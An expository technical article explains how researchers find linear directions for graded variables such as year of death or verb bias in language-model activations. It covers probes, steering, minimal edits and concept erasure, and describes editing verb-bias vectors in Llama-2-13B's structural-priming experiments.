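# Finding a direction for a graded variable in a language model's activations and editing it to chosen values

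## Directions, probes and interventions in language models

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible continuation. Its predictions depend on many properties of the text. Some are categories, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. Others are graded, meaning that they take a continuous range of values, such as the year a person died or how strongly a verb prefers one sentence structure over another. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside such networks, look for these properties in the intermediate numbers a model computes. They then change those numbers and check whether the output changes as expected. Most of this work has dealt with categories. *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables* (Zhou, McCoy and Frank, 2026) extended it to graded variables.

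### Activations and directions

Text enters a model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the model holds a list of numbers, often several thousand long, and it passes these lists through a stack of layers. The list at one layer and one token position is an activation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard design, in which each layer adds its output to the activation it receives rather than overwriting it. The running total at each position is the residual stream.

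Two kinds of component add to this total, attention heads and feed-forward blocks. Each layer has several attention heads working in parallel, which carry information between positions. A head assigns a weight to each position it can draw on, then adds the weighted sum of their contents to the total. Feed-forward blocks transform each position separately. Each layer takes its input from this total, so an edit at one layer can affect every later layer.

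The name "Dante Alighieri" breaks into several tokens, and only at the last of them can attention have combined information from the whole name, so researchers usually take the activation there. In Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta with seven billion parameters, that activation is a vector of 4,096 numbers, or a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. A direction in this space is a unit vector v, meaning a vector of length one. The coordinate of an activation h along it is the dot product v·h, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. This number gives how far the point lies along the direction. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares directions to a large set of sliders that the model adjusts for each input. If a direction represents the date of a person's death, Dante (1321) should have a lower coordinate along it than Carl Sagan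 (1996), and a person who died around 1660 should fall about halfway between them.

### Reading a year from a name

To find such a direction, researchers fit a probe, a simple model that predicts a variable from activations. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) fitted a probe to predict the year of death of 37,539 historical figures who died between 1000 BC and AD 2000. They ran each name through Llama-2 and saved the activation h at its last token. Their probe was linear, predicting the year as b + w·h, where w is a list of weights and b a constant. They fitted it with ridge regression, which chooses w and b to minimize the sum of the squared differences between predicted and true years plus a penalty on large weights. They then tested the probe on names not used to fit it.

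Dividing w by its length gives a direction v. The linear probe's prediction is then b + ‖w‖(v·h), so it depends only on v·h, the activation's coordinate along v.

Two scores measure how well a probe predicts. R² is one minus the sum of the squared prediction errors divided by the sum of the squared deviations of the true years from their mean. A perfect probe scores 1, and a probe that always guesses the mean scores 0. Spearman correlation compares only the order of the predictions with the order of the true values. Suppose three people died in 1300, 1600 and 1900, and a probe predicts 1550, 1600 and 1650. The Spearman correlation is 1 because the order is correct, but R² is only about 0.31 because the predictions span 100 years and the true values span 600.

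Gurnee and Tegmark's probes reached an R² of 0.785 on withheld names in the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 and 0.835 in the 70-billion-parameter version. Nonlinear probes did hardly better in the largest model and slightly worse in the smallest. These high scores are limited evidence that the probes capture fine gradations, because the labels span nearly three millennia and a probe can reach a high R² by getting the century roughly right. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, reproduced the result for the smaller model and found a median error of 95 years. Within any one century, the predicted order of deaths was almost unrelated to the true order (a correlation of 0.12).

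Activations have thousands of dimensions, and a probe with thousands of weights can memorise chance patterns in its training data. One remedy is to describe the activations by their principal components. The first principal component is the axis along which the activations of all the names vary most. The second is the axis of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the first, and so on. The coordinates along these axes are uncorrelated with one another. Keeping the first fifty components reduces each activation from 4,096 numbers to fifty. But the largest components may not track the variable of interest. In Gurnee and Tegmark's data, the first several mostly separated types of entity, such as books from songs. As they let the probe use more components, its Spearman correlation rose much faster than its R². They interpret this to mean that the model orders things in time along a few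 prominent axes, but the probe needs many more weights to convert the model's own scale into calendar years.

### Decodable information and information in use

A variable is decodable if a probe can predict it from the activations, but the language model may not use that information. In the review *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) counted this among the main limitations of probing and observed that early work had largely assumed that models use the information that probes decode.

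Later layers may never use the direction. For example, Barez and colleagues note that it could hold information left over from earlier processing. The probe may also build the variable out of other information, as Gurnee and Tegmark illustrate with maps. Suppose that a model stores only which country a place is in, with one yes-or-no direction per country. A probe for latitude can add up these directions, weighting each by its country's latitude, and so put every city at the centre of the right country. The latitudes then come from the labels used to train the probe, not from the model. A probe for years could do the same with directions for centuries.

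Withholding whole blocks of data from the fitting partly tests this worry. When Gurnee and Tegmark left out entire centuries, their measure of relative error for historical figures in the 7-billion-parameter model rose only from 0.129 to 0.133, where chance is 0.5. Barenholtz's result was less encouraging. He left out a fifth of the figures at a time, in consecutive blocks of death years, and R² on the missing block was just 0.19. The measures differ, so both findings can be true, but the second gives little reason to take a probe's dates literally outside the years it was fitted on.

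Barenholtz's main experiment shows even more clearly that a probe can decode a variable that is not used in any computation. He replaced the model's activations with static word vectors, which are fixed lists of numbers that summarise which words tend to occur near which others in a large body of text. No network processes the name or uses the date, but linear probes on these vectors still predicted the year of death with an R² between 0.42 and 0.57. With static vectors for whole Wikipedia entries, which settle in advance which person a name refers to, the R² was 0.80, compared with 0.82 for Llama-2-7B on the same people.

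Activations can also affect a model's answer when probes recover little about the variable from them. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied image models that count objects. In the middle layers, swapping activations at the objects' positions changed the answer, even though probes recovered little about the count there. In the final layer, probes read the count accurately from those positions, but swaps no longer affected the answer. Finding out what a model uses requires changing something inside it, because studying a probe's weights more closely is not enough either. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, broke a true-or-false probe into smaller features and found that those best aligned with its direction need not be the ones that drive the model's behaviour.

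### Adding a vector and interchanging a coordinate

The simplest intervention is to add a vector to the activation while the model runs, replacing h with h + αv, where α sets the strength. The vector v, called a steering vector, may be the direction of a probe or the difference between the average activations of two groups of inputs. To find a direction for years, one could subtract the average activation of names from the fourteenth century from that of names from the twentieth. If adding the result makes the model give later dates, the direction has some causal influence on the dates it gives. Barez and colleagues warn against concluding much more, since the same addition may shift several features at once, and a vector that works on one set of inputs can fail on another.

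An interchange is a more exact edit that uses two inputs, a base and a source. It replaces the base activation's coordinate along v with the source's and leaves everything orthogonal to v unchanged. For base activation h₁ and source activation h₂, the edited activation is h₁ + (v·h₂ − v·h₁)v. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) apply this to years of birth in *Pretty Linear Liars*. They give Llama-2-7B a person's name followed by "was born in 19", so that the next digit reveals the decade. The base might be someone born in the 1920s and the source someone born in the 1980s. If the model relies on v for the year of birth, its answer for the base person should move towards the 1980s. If such swaps leave the output almost unchanged, the direction is causally inert, even if a probe can read the year from it accurately.

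For a graded variable, adding a vector shifts every coordinate by the same amount, whereas an interchange sets every coordinate to the source's value. Suppose that two people have coordinates of 2 and 4 along the year direction, and the source has 5. Adding 3v moves them to 5 and 7, but an interchange moves both to 5. Because the source's coordinate comes from a real input, an interchange offers some protection against the known risk that an extreme edit will cause behaviour that no ordinary text would produce.

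### From categories to degrees

Such edits can work well on a categorical variable such as grammatical number. Hao and Linzen (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, studied BERT, a model that fills in missing words, on sentences where it had to choose between *is* and *are*. They trained a series of probes to tell singular subjects from plural ones and kept eight directions. Then they moved the activations' coordinates along these directions past zero, so that their signs flipped. When they made this edit at layer 8, at every position in the sentence, BERT went from choosing the correct verb 91.7% of the time to choosing the wrong one 84.6% of the time. They also checked for side effects, which are changes in something other than the target. Applying the same edit to words other than nouns and verbs did not harm BERT's predictions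 of those words, while an edit along eight random directions made its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, about 53 times as high.

More recent models behave similarly. In *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, Schiffman (2026) found a single axis for subject–verb agreement in each of six language models, the largest with 32 billion parameters. Flipping the coordinate along this axis inverted grammatical number throughout the text the models then generated.

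These experiments had an advantage because singular has exactly one opposite. The experimenter knows where to move the activation, and any point well past the boundary will do. Hao and Linzen got their strongest effect by subtracting five times each coordinate, which turns a coordinate of 1 into −4, whereas a mirror image would have been −1. The overshoot was not a problem, because they measured only which of two verb forms was more probable.

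A year has no opposite, so the experimenter has to choose a counterfactual value, the value that the edit is meant to install, and work out how far to move the activation to reach it. Dante's 1321, for example, could become 1400, 1850 or any other date. Zhou and colleagues compute the smallest change that makes a fitted probe output the chosen value. If the target is 1850 and the model now answers 1400, the change has the right sign but covers only about 15% of the distance. That might count as a success for a category if it crossed the boundary, but for a graded variable it is mostly a failure, even if every person's year moved in the right direction. The evidence for success has to come from what the model writes, because the edit was built to make the probe output 1850.

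### The linear representation hypothesis

These methods assume that a variable lies along a straight line. The linear representation hypothesis, as Park, Choe and Veitch state it in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis in Language Models*, is that models represent high-level concepts as directions. If that is right, the same direction should work for both measuring a concept and changing it.

The linear representation hypothesis is false if it is meant to cover every concept in every model. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists several counterexamples, including the days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. The weaker claim that some concepts are linear has plenty of support, but it is nearly impossible to refute because any failure can be treated as an exception. Lee and colleagues therefore want each claim to specify the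 model, the location within it, the variable and the dataset. They also want claims that a variable is linearly decodable kept separate from claims that the model uses it. The choice of label can also determine whether a linear probe succeeds. In a model trained on the board game Othello, linear probes did poorly at telling black pieces from white (62–75% accuracy) but reached 99% at telling the current player's pieces from the opponent's.

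Gurnee and Tegmark noted in 2023 that the evidence for the linear representation hypothesis came almost entirely from binary or categorical features. Two categories only need to fall on either side of a boundary, but for a graded variable such as the year, equal steps along the direction should correspond to equal spans of time, whether the step starts from 1300 or from 1900. The model's answers should also follow those steps as closely as the probe's readings do. Zhou and colleagues list the linear readout as a limitation of their method because it may miss variables that a model encodes nonlinearly. Linearity is therefore an assumption for any particular graded variable, and editing the variable to a range of chosen values is one way to test it.

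## From a graded label to a direction, and from a target value to an edit

Setting a graded variable to a chosen value requires a regression that relates the variable to a direction and a formula that converts the chosen value into a change in the activation. Zhou and colleagues supply both in a procedure they developed for verb bias, a verb's preference between two ways of saying the same thing ("gave a ball to the child" and "gave the child a ball"). They score this preference between 0 and 1. They used 2,200 vectors from Llama-2-13B, 100 for each of 22 verbs. Each vector is the average of the model's activations at the verb over ten prompts. Nothing in the procedure is specific to verbs, so it would work the same way for a year or a price.

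### From labelled vectors to a direction

Each vector h has 5,120 numbers and comes with a label y, the bias of its verb. Zhou and colleagues first run a principal component analysis (PCA) on the vectors and keep the top fifty components, so that h becomes a list z of fifty coordinates. They then standardise each coordinate by subtracting its mean μⱼ over the dataset and dividing by its standard deviation σⱼ:

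z̃ⱼ = (zⱼ − μⱼ) / σⱼ

A standardised coordinate of 2 means that the vector lies two standard deviations above average on that component. It means this both for the first component, along which the vectors differ most, and for the fiftieth, along which they may hardly differ at all. On these coordinates they fit a linear model,

η = β₀ + β·z̃

where β holds one coefficient per component. For a variable without bounds, such as a year, η is simply the predicted value, and they fit the model by ordinary least squares, which is ridge regression without the penalty.

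Memorising is a particular danger here because the 2,200 vectors carry only 22 distinct labels, fewer than even fifty coefficients. Zhou and colleagues therefore also check the readout on verbs left out of the fitting. The PCA also helps with the edit, since staying within the top components limits it to directions in which real vectors already vary a good deal. However, this means the method misses a variable stored along a direction with little variance.

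### Variables between 0 and 1

A straight line has no ceiling. For some vectors it could predict a verb bias of 1.2, which is not a possible preference. A generalised linear model avoids this with a link function g, which stretches the interval from 0 to 1 over the whole number line. The line is then a model of g(ŷ) instead of ŷ itself:

g(ŷ) = η = β₀ + β·z̃

The usual link is the logit, log(y/(1 − y)), the natural logarithm of the odds. Biases of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 have logits of −1.39, 0 and 1.39, so an edit that takes a verb from 0.8 to 0.2 has to change η by −2.77.

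The same change in bias requires a larger change in η near the ends of the scale. Going from 0.5 to 0.6 requires a change of 0.41 in η, while going from 0.89 to 0.99 requires 2.50, about six times as much. Using this link function therefore assumes that the language model's activations change linearly with the log-odds of the preference. If they change linearly with the preference itself, edits near the ends of the scale will overshoot.

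Zhou and colleagues fit the coefficients with beta regression, which *Extended-support beta regression* (2024) traces to 2004 work by Ferrari and Cribari-Neto. The method treats each label as a draw from a beta distribution, which covers the interval from 0 to 1 and is described here by a mean and a precision. It then finds the coefficients that make the observed labels most probable. For a given precision, the distribution narrows as its mean approaches 0 or 1, so an error of 0.1 counts for more at a mean of 0.95 than at 0.5.

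### The smallest change that reaches the target

If the regression model predicts η for a vector and the experimenter wants η*, the edit Δ must satisfy β·Δ = c, where c = η* − η is the required change. Under ordinary least squares, η* is the target value y* itself, and under beta regression it is g(y*). The constraint is one equation in fifty unknowns, so infinitely many edits satisfy it, and Zhou and colleagues choose the shortest.

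To find it, split Δ into a part along β and a part at right angles to β. The second part makes the edit longer and contributes nothing to β·Δ, so the shortest edit has none of it. What remains is Δ = tβ for some number t. Substituting this into the equation gives t‖β‖² = c, and hence

Δz̃ = (η* − η) β / ‖β‖²

The length of this edit is |c|/‖β‖. Since the standardised components are uncorrelated and each has a variance of one, ‖β‖ is also the standard deviation of η over the dataset. The length is therefore the number of standard deviations by which the edit moves the prediction, so we can tell from it whether a target lies within the range of ordinary vectors.

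Zhou and colleagues usually edit only some of the fifty components. They pick a set S, in the reported results the five components with the largest coefficients in absolute value, and put β_S in place of β, where β_S keeps those coefficients and drops the rest:

Δz̃ = (η* − η) β_S / ‖β_S‖²

An edit to fewer components still reaches the target, but it has to be longer. In practice, the measured effects did not differ significantly between edits to one, five and all fifty components. Most of the selected components were among the first ten.

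Next they multiply the edit by a strength α and add it to z̃. At α = 1 the regression's prediction equals the target, and smaller values move the prediction only part of the way there. Finally they undo the standardisation and then the PCA, which turns the fifty coordinates back into 5,120 numbers that can replace the original vector in the language model.

### What "smallest" means

The edit is the shortest when distance is measured in standard deviations. In raw activation units, a different edit is shorter and can point in a very different direction.

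In a toy case, two components have standard deviations 4 and 1, and a regression on people's year of death gives β = (0.3, 0.4), in centuries per standard deviation. To make the predicted death one century later, we set c = 1. Then ‖β‖² is 0.25 and the standardised edit is (1.2, 1.6). Multiplying by the standard deviations gives (4.8, 1.6) in raw units, which has length 5.06.

In raw units, the readout's weights are w = (0.3/4, 0.4/1) = (0.075, 0.4). By the same argument as before, the shortest raw edit is cw/‖w‖², which comes to (0.45, 2.42). Its length is 2.46, less than half that of the first edit, and it also changes the prediction by one century. But it moves 2.4 standard deviations along the quiet axis and only about 0.1 along the loud one. If the coordinates are roughly normal, a vector that started at the average would end up beyond about 99% of real vectors on the quiet axis. The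 two edits point 61 degrees apart.

| Edit that adds one century | In raw units | Raw length | In standard deviations | Length in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest in standard deviations | (4.8, 1.6) | 5.06 | (1.2, 1.6) | 2.00 |
| Shortest in raw units | (0.45, 2.42) | 2.46 | (0.11, 2.42) | 2.42 |
| Second component only | (0, 2.5) | 2.50 | (0, 2.5) | 2.50 |

The last row shows the edit from Zhou and colleagues' formula when S contains only the component with the larger coefficient. In this example, that edit is almost the same as the shortest raw edit, so the choice of S can undo much of the effect of standardising.

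The same comparison can be made without PCA. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the activations, whose entries say how each pair of numbers in the activation varies together. The smallest edit in units of natural variation is

Δh = cΣw / (w·Σw)

Statisticians call length in these units the Mahalanobis distance. It becomes ordinary distance once the coordinates are suitably rescaled, as *In-Distribution Steering* (2025) points out for steering in PCA space. Zhou and colleagues do this rescaling when they standardise the components they keep. When they edit all the retained components, their formula agrees exactly with this one within those components.

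Each entry of Σw is the covariance between one number in the activation and the readout w·h, and w·Σw is the variance of the readout. Dividing the covariance by the variance gives the slope from regressing that number on the readout. So the edit changes each number in the activation by the amount it typically differs between two inputs whose readouts differ by c.

The errors of an ordinary least-squares fit are uncorrelated with every predictor, so the covariance of each number in the activations with the readout equals its covariance with the true label. Σw is therefore the covariance of the activations with the label, which is also the first direction chosen by partial least squares, another regression method. In the toy case it is (1.2, 0.4), parallel to the edit (4.8, 1.6). The penalty in ridge regression breaks this equality, and beta regression does not guarantee it. For a label with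 two classes, the covariance is proportional to the difference between the class means, so the usual difference-of-means steering vector is a special case of this direction.

### Weights and patterns

An example from brain imaging shows why a good readout can have misleading weights. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, imagine two sensors. The first records a signal of interest plus a heartbeat, and the second records only the heartbeat. The best readout subtracts the second from the first, with weights (1, −1), and recovers the signal perfectly. The second sensor has a large weight only because it cancels the heartbeat, even though it contains none of the signal.

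To raise the signal by one unit, the shortest raw edit follows the weights and changes the sensors by (0.5, −0.5). The readout rises by one, but half of that rise comes from lowering the recorded heartbeat. If the signal and the heartbeat are unrelated, Σw points along (1, 0) and the corresponding edit is (1, 0), which is how the sensors would change if the signal had really risen by one unit. Haufe and colleagues call w a filter and Σw an activation pattern, and they recommend converting filters into patterns before drawing conclusions about where a signal is.

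In language models, a probe's weights w and the pattern Σw can point in very different directions. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) compared them for 150 probes that separate what it calls recovering states from failed ones, over 25 tasks and two models. The pattern was nearly identical to the difference of the class means, with a median cosine of 0.99. Its median cosine with the probe's weights was 0.30 in one model and 0.23 in the other, or angles above 70 degrees.

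This does not show which vector works better as an edit. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested that for two binary concepts, truthfulness and sentiment, in three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters. They built a series of directions ranging from a probe adjusted for covariance to the plain difference of means. They compared the directions with each one disturbing the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount, since otherwise a direction could score better just because it was applied more strongly.

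In all six combinations of model and concept, the best direction for steering lay closer to the difference of means than the best probe did. For truthfulness, the best probe shifted the model's preference for true answers only 21–64% as much as the difference of means. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the difference of means, and a direction between the two steered 27–56% better than the difference of means. Most of that advantage seems to have come from finding the directions on different texts from those used to test them, because with matched texts it vanished in two models and shrank in the third. These results are decent evidence for preferring Σw to w, though only for concepts with two classes.

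A drawback of Σw is that the covariance with a label includes everything correlated with that label. For example, people who died in 1300 include more monarchs and saints than people who died in 1900, and no film actors. An edit along Σw shifts all of these traits in proportion to the change in date. The result is a more typical activation for a later death, which helps if the concern is that the edited vector is unlike anything the model has processed. But if the model's answers change, the cause may be an occupation or nationality correlated with the date. The shortest raw edit has the opposite weakness, because it may change the readout largely through noise-cancelling terms that have little to do with dates.

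Neither measure depends on how the model uses its activations. In *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) propose a third, under which two activations are close if they lead to similar next-word probabilities. They also formulate steering as finding the smallest change to the activation that brings the probe's reading to a set value. With ordinary distance, the solution is to add the probe's weight vector. If distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new next-word distributions, the solution is a curved path that they call dual steering.

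When a model is completing "He is my", an edit from male to female should ideally move probability from "father" to "mother" and leave the probability of "friend" unchanged. Park and colleagues prove that dual steering disturbs such unrelated probabilities as little as possible if the concept can be separated cleanly from everything else in the output. In their example with Gemma-3-4B, a probe for third-person verbs was meant to turn "maintain" into "maintains", but adding it in the ordinary way also raised the probability of "to" along the way. Dual steering moved probability directly between the two verb forms. The proof covers only activations that feed straight into the output probabilities, which in a language model are those at the very end. An edit in a middle layer still has to pass through many later layers, and there is no comparable formula for its effect on the output.

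### Infinite targets and missing remainders

In one set of conditions, Zhou and colleagues set every verb's bias to exactly 0 or exactly 1. The logit is infinite at both values, so the formula prescribes an infinite edit. The same is true of any link function that maps the interval from 0 to 1 onto the whole number line. In practice, the code must use targets slightly inside the interval, and the choice of cut-off can greatly change the size of the edit. For example, the logit of 0.99 is 4.60 and that of 0.999 is 6.91. For a verb that starts at 0.5, the second target requires an edit about 50% larger than the first, although the two targets differ by less than 0.01. Zhou and colleagues describe these as exact edits to the target values and give no cut-off.

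The problem does not arise in Zhou, McCoy and Frank's earlier workshop paper, *Causal Interventions on Continuous Features in LLMs*. They edited a single component by a multiple of the difference between the current and the target bias, divided by that component's coefficient. Differences in bias never exceed 1, so the step is always finite. But the coefficient relates the component to a transformed bias, while the step uses the untransformed difference, and an unspecified constant has to make up for the mismatch. The step moves the vector in the right direction but doesn't guarantee that the regression then predicts the target.

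Exact zeros and ones can cause problems in the labels too. For a dataset with many zeros or many ones, *A general class of zero-or-one inflated beta regression models* (2011) combines the beta distribution with a separate probability of that exact value. Verb biases do not need this because they are averages of probability ratios that lie strictly between zero and one.

Taken literally, Zhou and colleagues' procedure edits the variable and also deletes the part of h that the top fifty PCA components leave out. Their last step rebuilds the vector from its edited coordinates, and the formula has no term for this remainder. They ran the PCA in scikit-learn, a standard software library, whose inverse function returns only the part described by the retained components plus the mean.

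How much this matters depends on the size of the remainder, which could be small for vectors that are already averages over ten prompts. The control condition uses the original vectors, so a difference between edited and unedited vectors could come partly from the deletion. Two edited conditions with different targets have lost the same remainder, so comparing them is safe. The deletion can be easily avoided by converting only the change Δz̃ back into 5,120 numbers and adding it to the original h, which leaves the rest of h unchanged.

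### Setting a value and erasing it

Older methods remove a variable from the activations instead of changing its value. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP) in *Null It Out* (2020). INLP trains a linear classifier for the unwanted property and deletes each vector's component along the classifier's weights, so that the classifier gives every input the same score. They note that, for a regression, this makes w·h zero for every vector. In the terms used above, this deletion is the shortest raw edit that sets the same target for every vector.

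One round of deletion is rarely enough. In the toy case, the two components have covariance (1.2, 0.4) with the year of death. Deleting the part of every vector along w = (0.075, 0.4) makes the old readout useless, but it leaves a covariance of (1.09, −0.20), so a new regression would still recover the year. INLP therefore keeps training a new classifier on what is left and deleting the direction it finds. Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds on word vectors to remove gender. A linear classifier's accuracy fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network could still recover gender 85% of the time.

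Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, found a way to do this in one step. Their method, least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), rests on a proof that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess exactly when the activations have zero covariance with the label. For a numerical label the same holds for linear regression with squared error. LEACE is the smallest edit of the form Ah + b that brings the covariance to zero. With a single numerical label and a least-squares readout ŷ, their formula reduces to

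h′ = h + (ȳ − ŷ) Σw / (w·Σw)

where ȳ is the mean label. This is the edit in units of natural variation, with the mean as everyone's target. Zhou and colleagues mention the kinship themselves and liken their standardising to the whitening step in LEACE, which rescales the data to have equal variance in all directions.

Belrose and colleagues prove that the LEACE eraser makes the smallest average squared change to the activations under every measure of size based on an inner product, including the raw and standardised ones. The choice of measure doesn't matter because erasure constrains each number in the activation separately, removing its covariance with the label. Setting one vector's readout to a target puts only a single constraint on all the numbers together, so the measure of size determines how much each one changes.

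Flipping a variable belongs to the same family. Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) prove in *MidSteer* that the smallest edit of this form that reverses the covariance with a binary label is the LEACE edit multiplied by two. This edit reflects each readout about the mean. Zhou and colleagues' flip is slightly different because it changes a bias of b to 1 − b, which reflects it about one half regardless of the data's mean.

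Erasing a variable and setting its value test different things. Researchers erase a variable to learn whether the model needs it. Belrose and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from every layer of LLaMA-7B, and its prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. Removing the same number of randomly chosen directions left the loss at 0.69. An older erasure method that ignores correlations between features raised it to 3.24 because it damaged other things as well. Anyone relying on that method alone would have overestimated how much the model depends on parts of speech. An edit that sets a value can mislead in the same way, so it needs comparable controls.

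Even a clean erasure gives little evidence about whether a model uses a variable's graded values. If the model gives less accurate dates after the year is erased, it was using something in that direction, but that may have been only a rough division between ancient and modern. To show that the model treats 1600 as lying between 1300 and 1900, researchers have to set the year to each of the three values and compare the answers.

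Setting every vector to one common value with the least-squares edit above amounts to erasure followed by adding the same vector to every activation. Adding a constant does not restore the covariance. If every verb is set to a bias of 0.9 and the differences between verbs disappear from the model's behaviour, erasure alone would also be expected to produce that result. Evidence that the edit installed a value would come from repeating it with targets of 0.5 and 0.1 and finding that the model's preference moves down with the target.

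## Verb bias: editing a graded grammatical preference

English has two common ways to describe handing something over. In the double-object construction (DO), both objects follow the verb directly, as in "I gave her a book". In the prepositional dative (PD), the recipient follows a preposition, as in "I gave a book to her". The meanings are nearly the same, but verbs differ in which construction they favour. *A Scalable Pipeline for Estimating Verb Frame Frequencies Using Large Language Models* (2025) used GPT-4o to parse sentences and found that "teach" strongly prefers DO ("teach the dog a trick"), while "ship" prefers PD ("ship the crate to its owner"). "Give" and "send" occur freely in both, and "donate" hardly allows DO. Verb bias is how strongly a verb favours one construction over the other. Zhou and colleagues score it from 0 (always DO) to 1 (always PD).

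Language models have similar preferences, which correlate with human ones across verbs. In *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) measured how much higher a model's surprisal is for each of 80 dative verbs in its rarer construction than in its usual one. They compared these differences with 50,000 human choices between the two constructions. The correlation was 0.79 for Llama-2-7B and ranged from 0.61 for the smallest GPT-2 to 0.83 for Llama-2-70B. Verb bias is therefore a graded variable in model behavior, but it is still an open question whether a single direction in the activations represents it.

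### Structural priming and the inverse frequency effect

Zhou and colleagues use structural priming, the tendency to repeat a sentence structure just encountered, to see the influence of verb bias. A speaker is more likely to say "The baker gave the lady the cake" after hearing "The girl gave the boy the ball" than after hearing "The girl gave the ball to the boy". The sentence the speaker hears is called the prime, and the sentence the speaker then says is called the target.

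How strongly a sentence primes its structure depends partly on its verb. English speakers mostly use "bring" with PD, so the DO sentence "The zookeeper brings the giraffe some food" is slightly unexpected, more so than the same sentence with "gives". *Do Children (and Adults) Benefit From a Prediction Error Boost* explains that people are more likely to reuse DO right after a "bring" prime than after a "give" prime. This is the inverse frequency effect, in which a structure primes more strongly the rarer it is with the prime's verb.

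Psychologists have two main theories of priming, and only one predicts this effect. According to the transient activation theory, a structure stays active in memory briefly after use, which makes it easier to use again. The leftover activation does not depend on the verb. According to the implicit learning theory, listeners predict the structure from the verb, compare the prediction with what they hear, and adjust their expectations in proportion to the error. A DO sentence with "bring" produces a larger error than one with "give", so it causes a larger adjustment. Both processes could operate at once.

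Zhou, Frank and McCoy (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning a Type of Error-Driven Learning?*, looked for the effect in language models. They placed a prime before a target sentence, measured the model's preference for the PD version of the target, and plotted this preference against the PD bias of the prime's verb, with one point for each of 22 verbs. If the model shows the inverse frequency effect, the line should slope downwards whichever construction the prime has. When the prime's verb has a higher PD bias, a DO prime is more surprising and pushes the model harder towards DO, while a PD prime is less surprising and pushes it less towards PD.

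To check this reasoning, they fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 on one prime at a time. Fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights in response to its prediction errors, so it should produce the effect, and both lines did slope downwards. They then put the prime in the prompt instead, leaving the weights unchanged. GPT-2 models of all sizes had slopes near zero, but Llama-2-13B's were negative. When the recipient was a pronoun ("brought him a plate"), its slopes were −0.059 after PD primes and −0.099 after DO primes. With a slope of −0.099, replacing a verb that always takes DO with one that always takes PD in the prime would lower the target's PD preference by about ten percentage points. With full noun phrases, the slopes were −0.066 and −0.177, but both reported confidence intervals included zero.

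Other work on models also finds the inverse frequency effect, though priming in models is less regular than in people. *Do Language Models Exhibit Human-like Structural Priming Effects?* (Jumelet, Zuidema and Sinclair, 2024) found that rarer elements in a prime strengthen priming. But when prime and target shared no words, priming worked in both directions for only 26–38% of the sentences, and for the rest one construction gained and the other lost. *Patterns of Priming in Production* (Pucci, Li and Sinclair, 2026) found that when models write their own completions, priming increases the rarer DO construction by a larger proportion, as the inverse frequency effect predicts, but increases PD more in absolute terms.

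### Turning primes into vectors

In the editing experiments, Zhou and colleagues replace the prime with a vector. They use the same 22 verbs and a set of 23,100 artificially generated sentences. Their main results are for Llama-2-13B, which has 40 layers. They report no qualitative difference in two Llama 3 models, one with one billion parameters and the other with eight billion.

For each verb and construction, they string together several sentences that share the verb and the construction but no other content words. They record the activation at the verb of the last sentence, when the model has processed the earlier sentences (the primes) and this verb, but not the words that show which construction follows. Averaging the activations over ten such sequences gives one steering vector. At each layer, they compute 50 vectors for each of the 44 combinations of verb and construction, for a total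 of 2,200.

They then present a target sentence without any primes and add the vector to the activation at its verb, in the layer from which the vector came. The target's verb is never the same as the prime's, because repeating a verb strengthens priming by itself. To measure the result, they compare the probabilities that the model gives to the two versions of the target:

PD preference = p(PD version) / (p(PD version) + p(DO version))

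If the PD version is three times as probable as the DO version, the preference is 0.75. A verb's bias b is the average preference over all of its sentences without any steering vector, and it serves as the label for the regression.

The labels therefore describe one model's preferences on one set of sentences, and they can differ from the usual biases of English. Zhou and colleagues' 2025 study of priming found that GPT-3 strongly favoured PD when the recipient was a full noun phrase and DO when it was a pronoun, as did the other models. A poster on the editing work by Zhou and colleagues lists "bring" as highly DO-biased, although psychologists usually classify it as PD-biased. These differences do not harm the experiment, because an edit to a model's activations should be judged against that model's own preferences.

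In Experiment 1, the vectors caused priming from layer 15 onwards. For every target verb, vectors from PD primes raised the PD preference and vectors from DO primes lowered it. At layer 10, the two kinds of vector often pushed the preference in the same direction. One likely reason is that each steering vector is a complete average activation rather than a difference between two averages, so it includes whatever PD and DO primes have in common. If that shared content favours one construction, it will push every target the same way until the difference between the primes is large enough to outweigh it.

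### Reversing and flattening the effect of the verb

Experiment 2 edits the verb bias in these vectors before adding them to the targets. It keeps fifty principal components and edits the five with the largest coefficients. There are four conditions. In the Unchanged condition, the vectors keep their original bias. In the Flip condition, a bias of b becomes 1 − b, so a verb at 0.8 moves to 0.2. One Fully Biased condition gives every verb a bias of 0, and the other gives every verb a bias of 1.

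For each prime verb, Zhou and colleagues average the PD preference over all targets with other verbs. They then plot the 22 averages against the verbs' original biases and fit a line. If the edited direction carries the influence of verb bias, Flip should reverse the slope of the Unchanged line, and the Fully Biased lines should be flat because every verb now has the same bias.

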